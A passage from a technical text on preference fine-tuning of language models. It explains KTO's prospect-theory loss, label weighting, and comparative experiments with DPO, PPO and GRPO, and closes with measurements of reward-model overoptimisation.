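KTO takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose *prospect theory* describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each extra dollar matters less as the gain or loss grows, and losses matter more than gains of the same size. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value of money for a typical person as

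value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

Gaining $100 has a value of 57.5 by this formula and losing $100 has a value of about −129, so a person with these values would refuse an even bet of $100. Gaining $200 has a value of 106, less than twice the value of gaining $100.

KTO keeps the reference point and the flattening on both sides of it. It replaces the power function with the logistic function because the power function made training numerically unstable. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that DPO fits a general definition of loss functions of this kind, with the rejected response supplying the reference point.

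The connection to psychology is fairly loose. The "gain" is a change in the model's log-probability, which labellers never see. The default weights of 1 leave out loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory, and the recommended settings mostly give desirable examples slightly more total weight than undesirable ones. The researchers say that a value function for money almost certainly differs from the way people judge text. The curve's experimental results are a better reason to use it than its link to psychology.

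### Estimating the reference point

In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy for the given prompt, so a response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio is above the average for the policy's own responses.

Measuring the divergence would require new samples from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO instead uses the responses already in the batch but pairs each one with the wrong prompt. The first prompt gets the second response, the second gets the third, and so on, and the last gets the first. KTO then sets z₀ to the average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or to zero if the average is negative. For example, if four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of +1.2, −0.4, +0.9 and +0.3, z₀ is 0.5 for the whole batch.

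The correct pairs would give a poor estimate of the divergence because training pushes the log-ratios of responses labelled good or bad to extremes. But the mismatched pairs give a biased estimate too. The policy would not answer a legal question with a recipe, so the recipe's log-ratio there may have little to do with the divergence on legal questions. Replacing negative averages with zero also pushes the estimate upwards. If the true average were zero and the estimates varied around it with a standard deviation of 1 nat, they would average 0.4 nats after the replacement. The estimate can also be too low, because the policy may learn to make undesirable responses less probable after any prompt.

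Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias by pointing out that people also judge new examples against whatever they saw recently. This analogy doesn't show that the bias helps training. They also say that if the reference policy is an SFT model trained on the same desirable responses, the estimate of z₀ quickly approaches zero, so a developer can set it to zero and save the extra computation.

The program treats z₀ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so the loss doesn't push the divergence down, and z₀ affects only the size of the updates. In the example with a log-ratio of +2, changing z₀ from 0.5 to zero changes the update weight by less than 1%, while a z₀ of 20 would roughly halve it. So at β = 0.1, z₀ matters mainly after the policy has moved far from the reference policy.

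### Weights for unequal numbers of labels

Binary datasets often contain many more labels of one kind than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

(λ_D × number desirable) / (λ_U × number undesirable) is between 1 and 1.5

With 1 desirable example for every 10 undesirable ones, *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends keeping λ_U, the weight on each undesirable example, at 1 and setting λ_D, the weight on each desirable example, between 10 and 15. The total weight on desirable examples is then 1 to 1.5 times the total on undesirable ones. This range comes from experiments, in which a ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on one mixture of datasets and 1 to 1 on another. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters most, the paper suggests a ratio below 1.

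The weights also determine whether training favors a response that users disagree about. Suppose a share p of users label the response desirable and the rest label it undesirable. On balance, the updates make the response more likely if p × λ_D is greater than (1 − p) × λ_U. With equal weights, this requires approval from more than half of users. With λ_D = 10 and λ_U = 1, it requires approval from more than 1 in 11, or about 9%, which is also the average approval rate in a dataset with 1 desirable label for every 10 undesirable ones.

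Balancing the weights therefore changes the standard from "most people approve" to "more people approve than usual". This is sensible if users rarely bother to praise good answers. But if the approval rate is low because most answers are bad, KTO will raise the probability of a response that 85% of users rejected.

When contradictory comparisons are split into binary labels, KTO with equal weights similarly makes the majority's preferred response more likely relative to the other one, however probable each was under the reference policy. The best DPO policy does depend on those reference probabilities. If 60% of people prefer C to A but the reference policy produces A 99 times as often as C, the best DPO policy at β = 0.1 chooses C over A only 37% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues present KTO's behaviour as an advantage for noisy data, but acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts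 with many theories of fairness.

The researchers found that KTO usually works best with a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's, and they suggest starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with the AdamW optimiser. If the log-ratios of desirable and undesirable responses both fall, the learning rate is probably too high. They recommend β = 0.1 in most cases, a smaller value for a model already fine-tuned on the same data, and up to 0.5 for a model that is already very good.

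### The original experiments

The first experiments, published in 2024, used Pythia and Llama models of about 1 billion to 30 billion parameters and three public datasets of comparisons. KTO received each pair as two separate binary labels. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the dataset's preferred responses. After SFT, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. Models trained with DPO but without SFT produced long, rambling answers and sometimes invented whole conversations.

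In one experiment, which trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-β-SFT on the UltraFeedback dataset, KTO's advantage over DPO depended on the test. KTO scored 53.5% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for DPO and 39.0% for the model before preference training. The two methods differed much less on some other tests, by 0.4 points for general knowledge and 0.8 for programming. On a multilingual question-answering test, KTO scored 31.2, below DPO's 36.5.

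Two further experiments tested whether KTO needed both halves of each pair. In the first, the researchers removed up to 90% of the desirable responses from Llama 7B's training data. With λ_D, the weight on desirable responses, raised to 13.33, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the complete pairs.

In the second, they trained Mistral 7B on only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. This model won 63.1% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of nearly 4 points, so the gap between DPO and KTO with less data could be chance. Human judges saw a clearer difference between KTO on all the data, which won 72.9%, and DPO, which won 62.1%.

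These tests show that KTO doesn't need pairs, but every "desirable" response had still beaten an alternative. The experiments did not include labels from users who had seen only one response.

The researchers also changed parts of the loss, again using Zephyr and UltraFeedback. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None after SFT | 39.0% | 46.3% |
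| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| Standard KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO with z₀ = 0 | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO without a reference policy | 47.5% | 51.6% |
| KTO with DPO's logarithmic curve | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| KTO with no levelling off | 42.0% | 6.1% |

The last row is in effect the simple rule from the start of this section, because every update keeps its full strength. The model did slightly better at school mathematics but lost nearly all its ability on BIG-Bench Hard. Replacing KTO's curve with DPO's, which keeps producing strong updates on badly wrong examples, removed most of the advantage on GSM8K and all of it on BIG-Bench Hard. The shape of the curve therefore mattered more than z₀ or the reference policy in these runs.

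Simpler methods can also use binary labels. In *conditional SFT*, the developer trains the model on responses marked as good or bad, then prompts it with the marker for good responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that conditional SFT did significantly worse than DPO for models with at least 13 billion parameters. They also tried PPO's clipped loss on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for each preferred response and −1 for each rejected one. This method matched DPO on every model except the largest, but it was sensitive to its settings.

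*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends KTO when the labels are already binary, especially if one kind greatly outnumbers the other. For comparisons, it predicts that DPO will work better when the labels contain little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may then ignore difficult examples that are correctly labelled. It predicts that KTO will do better on noisier data, and suggests that this is why KTO outperformed DPO on public datasets.

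### Later results in mathematics, code and factual questions

Other researchers have since found that KTO can match or beat training on pairs, though the gain is usually much smaller than 13.5 points. In about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the choice of loss among 20 variants of DPO changed results by about one percentage point, and that the ranking of training algorithms depended on model size and task.

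*Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared KTO on mathematics with IRPO, a pairwise method that repeats DPO over several rounds with an added SFT term. In each round, the current model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. Both methods trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The paper also introduced the Step-KTO method, which adds a binary label for every step of a solution. Llama 3.1 70B supplied these labels. The total loss was the ordinary KTO loss plus a loss for the steps, each of which had its own log-ratio and reference point.

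The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 53.4% before the first round.

| Round | IRPO (pairs) | KTO | Step-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 57.2% | 59.4% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 55.4% | 60.6% | 63.2% |

The pairwise method was ahead of KTO after one round of training, but it then got worse while KTO improved, and KTO finished ahead. Two 70-billion-parameter models were trained for only one round, and KTO led IRPO by 1.2 points on one and tied with it on the other.

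The step labels added 2.6 points over KTO in the third round, or 13 problems out of 500. On 40 problems from a school competition, Step-KTO led by 47.5% to 35.0%, a difference of only five problems. The labels also slightly improved the reasoning behind correct answers. Before training, 27.3% of correct solutions contained a faulty step, according to an AI checker. KTO reduced this to 21.1% and Step-KTO to 19.9%, so most of the improvement came without step labels.

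Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, applied the same idea to programs. A program can contain three correct functions and one faulty one, but training on a single undesirable label for the whole program lowers the probability of all four. The researchers had a language model divide reference solutions into functions and write tests for each. They inserted each function from a new solution into the reference program and ran its tests, so that errors elsewhere in the new solution could not affect the result.

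These labels identified the faults. Substituting correct versions of the functions marked as faulty made 74.9% of the failing programs pass their original tests. Doing the same for an equal number of randomly chosen functions fixed only 32.9%.

The effect on the trained models was much smaller. These are the results on BigCodeBench Hard, a set of 148 programming tasks:

| Model | DPO | KTO | KTO with function labels |
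|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 5.4% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 11.5% | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 11.5% | 12.2% | 12.8% |

KTO and DPO scored nearly the same on this and the other programming tests. Function labels raised the smallest model's score from 6.1% to 6.8%, which is one more task solved. Nechnech and colleagues report this as a gain of 11.5%, which is the relative increase. The advantage over KTO persisted in three training runs with different random seeds, so it may be real even though it is small.

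Much of the benefit came from programs that passed all their original tests but contained a function that failed its own tests. Each model's training data included more than a thousand of these programs. Without the conflicting function labels, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on BigCodeBench Hard fell back to KTO's 11.5%.

Running the code also gave better labels than asking a language model to judge it. GPT-5.4 mini's labels matched the test results for 94.1% of faulty functions but only 52.2% of correct ones, so it marked nearly half of the correct functions as bad. Training on these labels made the model worse. The step labels in mathematics also came from a language model, so they call for some caution, although the model trained on them did improve.

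Both of these studies kept desirable and undesirable examples fairly balanced and built them from several solutions to the same problem. *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used data that was closer to being binary from the start. Qwen3-8B answered factual questions with and without written reasoning. The reasoning was labelled desirable if the model was right only with it, and undesirable if the model was right only without it. This gave 4,830 desirable and 2,143 undesirable examples, all unpaired.

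On this data, KTO made Qwen3-8B about one point more accurate than SFT did on two short-answer tests, but scored lower than SFT on long factual answers. On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, KTO was less accurate than SFT on the same short-answer tests, by 2.5 and 7.6 points. Wang and colleagues improved on KTO by giving more weight to sequences of reasoning steps typical of good or bad examples, such as a check that followed a recalled fact. This raised both models' accuracy on the short-answer tests, and made the distilled model more accurate than SFT had.

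The experiment did not include a DPO comparison because the data contained no preference pairs, and its labels were only mildly imbalanced, at a little over two to one. The evidence that KTO can work with ten undesirable labels for every desirable one still comes from the original Llama 7B experiment.

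## Choosing a method for the data at hand

The choice of method depends mostly on what feedback a developer has and whether it is practical to generate new responses during training. A developer can read down this table and start with the first row that fits.

| Feedback | New responses during training | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| A program that checks answers | Yes | GRPO, or DPO on fresh pairs |
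| A reward model that is reliable on these prompts | Yes | DPO on fresh pairs, GRPO or PPO |
| Comparisons of the model's own responses | No | DPO |
| Comparisons of other models' responses | No | SFT on the chosen responses, then DPO |
| Single responses marked desirable or undesirable | No | KTO |
| No labels, only prompts | No | DPO on pairs from a larger and a smaller model |

KTO is also worth testing on comparisons with very noisy labels.

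Limited memory can rule out some methods. PPO normally keeps a policy, a reference, a reward model and a critic loaded. If each has 8 billion parameters at 16 bits, the weights alone take 64 gigabytes. GRPO and DPO on fresh pairs need no critic, so their weights take 48 gigabytes, or 32 if a checking program replaces the reward model. DPO on a fixed dataset needs only the policy's 16 gigabytes if the developer stores the reference's log-probabilities first.

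### DPO against PPO in 2024

PPO outperformed DPO in two controlled studies from 2024. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the 170,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and called the rest ties.

The gap was far larger on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none and wrote a lot of meaningless code. DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while PPO learned from the model's own programs and their test results.

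PPO did this well only after careful tuning. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO cut the same model's score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference policy raised it to 44.4%. A developer without time for such tuning could easily end up with a worse model than they started with.

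Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained Tülu 2 13B with each method on the same labels, using five datasets of up to 60,908 pairs. PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from one dataset, the 2023 Chatbot Arena votes, where DPO training made the model much less safe.

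The data mattered more than the algorithm. The SFT model averaged 56.8. Training it with DPO on Chatbot Arena votes from 2024 lowered the average to 51.5, while using UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI labeller rates several aspects of each response separately, raised it to 61.0.

The same experiments show why the reward model should be reliable on the prompts in use, a condition listed in the table. A Llama 3 8B model scored 65.8 after PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, compared with 64.1 after DPO. When Ivison and colleagues mixed in more mathematics and coding prompts, the PPO score fell to 58.9. The same change lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.4 points, so the size of the drop is hard to predict.

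Neither study isolates the effect of the algorithm, because PPO learned from responses the policy had just generated, whereas DPO mostly learned from a fixed dataset.

### Fresh pairs against fixed pairs

DPO can also train on fresh responses if a reward model or a checking program labels them. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this to separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the response-generating copy of the model to match the policy. A program checked answers in the mathematics runs, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses in the chat runs. The last two columns are chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

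| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, generating copy never updated | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, copy updated every step | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

On all three tests, DPO trained only on the starting model's responses gained roughly half as much as DPO trained on fresh responses. In mathematics, updating the response-generating copy of the model only every 100 steps closed the gap, with a score of 58.9. Less frequent updates are useful because many machines can then generate responses in parallel without waiting for the latest policy.

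DPO on fresh pairs and GRPO were about equally good. On Arena-Hard, GRPO scored higher with GPT-4o as the judge, but DPO scored higher, 62.8 to 59.1, with an older version of GPT-4. For this model, using fresh pairs mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The fixed pairs in this experiment came from the starting model, so fixed pairs from other models could do worse.

This result seems to conflict with the programming results of Xu and colleagues, who also tried DPO on newly generated programs and found that it still lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on APPS, from 38.6% to 34.2%. One possible reason is that when the model could not solve a problem, they used a correct program from the dataset as the chosen response, which may have taught the model to recognise a program's source instead of its faults. Lanchantin and colleagues instead skipped problems where every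 attempt was right or every attempt was wrong.

#### Why fixed pairs work less well

A reward model fitted to the fixed comparisons adds no information about what people want, so it is not obvious why using it to label fresh responses should help.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested five explanations for that gap. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so that only the source of the responses differed, and compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. An 11-billion-parameter preference model was used in place of human judges. Online training gave better results on all four tasks, even though they tuned the settings only for offline training.

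| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data covers more kinds of response | Save the data from an online run, shuffle it and train on it | Little improvement on three of the four tasks |
| The fixed responses are too poor | Use pairs from the final online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| Training on fixed pairs makes the policy worse at judging responses | Measure how well each policy classifies the labelled pairs | It was better at classifying but worse at writing |
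| Losses that compare two responses cause the gap | Use SFT on the better response of each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The policies are too small | Increase them from 770 million to 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

The shuffled data contained the same examples as the successful online run, so their order must matter. But a little shuffling did no harm, which fits the finding that the copy of the model that generates the examples can be many updates old.

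The second row may be the most useful in practice. Training on pairs of excellent responses improved the SFT model very little, probably because it hardly ever wrote anything like them. Fixed data worked much better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model. A developer who can generate responses only once should therefore generate them with the model they are about to train.

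These policies were small by current standards, and Tang and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time. Their main result has held up in the larger experiments of 2025.

Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem by Song and colleagues that offers a partial explanation. According to the theorem, training on fixed comparisons is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data covers the responses of every possible policy, whereas online reinforcement learning needs data that covers only the best policy's responses.

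In an example from Xu and colleagues, the only label prefers C to A. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the policy stops giving A, even if it then gives the unlabelled response B 90% of the time and C only 10%. The proof that PPO avoids such a policy assumes a reference policy that never gives B, which is unrealistic for a language model. But in a small simulation with eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled response from 0.11 to 0.23.

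The hybrid method HyPO applies the DPO loss to a fixed set of preference pairs and a KL penalty to fresh samples from the policy. The fresh samples need no labels, so the method suits a developer who can generate responses but has no reward model they trust.

#### Repairing a fixed dataset

SFT on the chosen responses before DPO can help when the compared responses come from other models. Xu and colleagues tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and safety comparisons. When they applied DPO to an SFT model trained on unrelated instructions, only 55.4% of the resulting model's responses were safe. Adding SFT on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%.

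Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised safety again, to 80.8%, and made the model much more helpful. Also removing pairs in which both responses were safe raised safety to 95.8%, but it made the model less helpful than before any filtering, because the model had been learning from those pairs which of two safe answers was more useful. Filtering works best when it removes pairs from which the model can learn nothing useful.

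### Training in rounds

Between a fixed dataset and fully online training, a developer can alternate between generating pairs and training on them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic loop for DPO:

1. Generate several responses to each prompt with the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Make a pair from the highest-scoring response (chosen) and the lowest-scoring one (rejected).
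4. Update the policy with the DPO loss.
5. Repeat with new responses.

Suppose the policy in the three-answer example gives four responses per round, and the reward model ranks C above B and B above A. The table shows how often each pair comes up at the start, when the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and after training has changed them to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

| Pair | At the start | Later |
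|---|---|---|
| C over A | 54% | 15% |
| B over A | 34% | 0.1% |
| C over B | 5% | 44% |
| No pair, because all four responses match | 7% | 41% |

At the start, most pairs teach the policy to avoid A. Once the policy rarely gives A, most of the remaining pairs compare C with B, a choice it still sometimes gets wrong. If the dataset had been collected at the start, its pairs would still be comparing answers with A.

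Before each round, the developer either keeps the original reference or replaces it with the latest policy. If the developer keeps it, the loss still measures the total change since the start. Replacing it lets the changes from each round add up, as in reinforcement learning with a refreshed reference. In either case, if the rounds are long, the developer can compute the reference's log-probabilities once per round and then unload the reference model.

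Xu and colleagues ran DPO in rounds, replacing the reference policy in each one. On HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO scored an average of 0.611 on a separate reward model, compared with 0.678 for DPO in rounds and 0.718 for PPO, so the rounds closed a little under two-thirds of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. On SafeRLHF, 99.9% of responses were safe after four rounds, about the same as with PPO, but they were much less helpful than PPO's.

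Rounds are slow when people supply the labels, because training has to wait for each new batch. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use automatic checks to score each response on qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and infer from a user's past choices how that user trades one quality off against another. They then ask only about pairs that those choices don't settle. They report better results than competing methods with the same number of questions.

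### Recipes from open models

Tülu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has one of the best-documented preference stages. Its developers had several strong models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, respond to 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the responses for about $10,000. Each preference pair contained the highest-scoring response and a lower-scoring one. Training on these pairs with DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0.

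The institute trained its OLMo 2 models with almost the same procedure, and the 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 50.0 to 54.8. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also describes a reinforcement learning stage with rewards that a program can check. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this stage used mathematics problems and prompts with explicit constraints. The developers trained this model with GRPO, so they needed no reward model at that stage.

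*OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO to train an agent for long research tasks without the expense of online reinforcement learning. The SFT model made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The developers paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. The attempts came from the model itself, so they are the kind of fixed data that the experiments above support using.

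These recipes show that a preference stage can work, but not which parts of it are necessary. Tülu 3's gain of 5.8 points could have come from the strong models' responses, GPT-4o's judgements, the choice of prompts or the DPO loss. Comparing recipes doesn't identify the source, since they also differ in their starting models and earlier training, so experiments need to change one part and keep the rest fixed.

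### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data without the strong models or GPT-4o's scores. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, while the prompts, the SFT model and the DPO loss stayed the same. The resulting model averaged 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 from the original data.

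Their explanation is that DPO learns mainly from the difference in quality, or *delta*, between two responses. Neither response has to be better than what the model can already write. They tested this directly by training Llama 3.2 3B on responses with different numbers of bold headings:

| Training | Average headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
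| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards three headings, while DPO taught it that more headings were better. The result also shows a danger of DPO. Because the pairs didn't indicate how many headings were too many, the model went on to turn nearly every word into a heading.

Preference labels don't have to be right every time. GPT-4o agreed with the rule "prefer the larger model" on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, but training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, no better than training on the rule's. There is also a proof, for logistic regression, that learning to prefer a weak teacher's labels to an even weaker teacher's will usually improve a student that already outperforms both. In a problem with many dimensions, the teachers' errors are mostly unrelated to the student's, so they rarely reinforce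 the student's errors. Training for too long can still teach the student the teachers' errors.

The "weak" model in the Tülu experiment, Qwen 2.5 3B, had about the same average score as the SFT model but scored 63.1% on the MATH benchmark, compared with the SFT model's 31.2%. Some of the improvement in mathematics could therefore have come from a better teacher. GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, gives cleaner evidence because Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2% on it, well below the SFT model's 76.0%. Training the SFT model to prefer Qwen 2.5 1.5B's responses to those of a 0.5-billion-parameter model still raised its score to 79.8%.

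*Olmo 3* (2025) adopted the idea for its preference stage. A set of responses no longer helped as SFT examples, but became useful again when paired with worse ones for DPO training. The prompts included 19,365 that required precise instruction-following and 13,236 about Python algorithms.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) treats noise in weak models' responses as the main obstacle. It compares a small model before and after preference training, and generates the chosen responses by favouring tokens that the training made more probable. It then trains a larger model on these responses, first with SFT and then with DPO, using the larger model's own responses as the rejected ones. The average gain over the original models on two chat benchmarks was about 16.5%.

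A larger difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing Qwen models of different sizes and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average difference reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets left the trained model worse than it was after SFT. Both took the chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. During training, the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when even the rejected responses are much better than the trained model's own, because training then makes good answers less likely.

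## Deciding how far the policy may move

To stop training before overoptimization makes the policy worse, a developer needs to know roughly where quality peaks and how that point depends on the reward model and the data.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score throughout.

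They used two optimisation methods, PPO with no KL penalty and *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses from the unchanged starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but had a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. The gold score is this erratic on single prompts, and its smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

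The averages follow two simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and measure the gold score relative to the start:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In these two formulas α and β are constants fitted to the measurements, so this β is not the penalty coefficient. The peak is where the slope is zero:

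best-of-n: α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β)

reinforcement learning: α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. If α = 1 and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8.

The formulas also show what it costs to miss the peak. Whatever the constants, the share of the best possible gain depends only on how far off the divergence is:

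| KL divergence | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak's | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the ideal divergence does less harm than continuing to twice the ideal, so a developer who is unsure should stop early. The reinforcement learning formula fails when divergence is very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then passed a test on larger values by predicting the results up to n = 60,000.

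### Counting nats under best-of-n

Best-of-n changes no parameters, but it does change the distribution of responses, and the usual formula for its divergence from the starting model is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting model by giving each response a number u between 0 and 1 for its rank among the starting model's responses, where 1 is the best. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the best of n has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The log-ratio of the two densities is therefore log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

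The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. In the three-answer example, where C scores highest and has probability 0.2, best-of-16 returns C 97% of the time, and the exact divergence is 1.47 nats, not the 1.8 the formula gives. With n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats, but the true divergence cannot exceed 1.61. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values and proposes a better estimator for such cases. Long responses rarely repeat, so the formula causes less error for them.

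A budget of 6 nats from a best-of-n experiment is little help in deciding when to stop PPO, because divergences under the two methods are not interchangeable. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more divergence both to reach its peak and to pass it. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, and its divergence grows only with log n, whereas PPO builds each update on the last and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing either score.

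A large n can hurt performance when the reward model is inaccurate. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the shortfall from the best policy grows at least in proportion to √n times the reward model's error. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 would make that lower bound ten times as large.

### What moves the peak

Policies could be optimised further against larger proxies. The fitted β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, which moves the peak further out and raises it. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons did no better than one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 did much better.

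The size of the policy had surprisingly little effect on the divergence at which its gold score peaked. The peak came at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although the larger policy gained less because it started out better.

Gao and colleagues based the earlier finding that a KL penalty works much like early stopping on runs with different penalty coefficients. At a given divergence, the gold score was about the same whatever the coefficient. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they tested the penalty with only one policy size and one reward model size. If the result holds generally, a developer can look for the best divergence by comparing copies of the policy saved during one run, which takes much less compute than a separate run for each coefficient.

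Two kinds of error explain the shape of the curves. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise:

expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

With equal variances, a proxy gain of 2 means a true gain of only 1, but the true reward still never falls. It can fall only if the proxy errs more systematically on responses unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where readers would prefer a shorter answer.

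### The same pattern without a reward model

Overoptimization also happens in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (whose loss stops pushing a pair apart once the margin is large enough). They tried seven penalty coefficients for each method and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset.

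Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With a weak penalty, most of the largest models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and got worse almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower than DPO did at the same coefficient, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no overoptimization.

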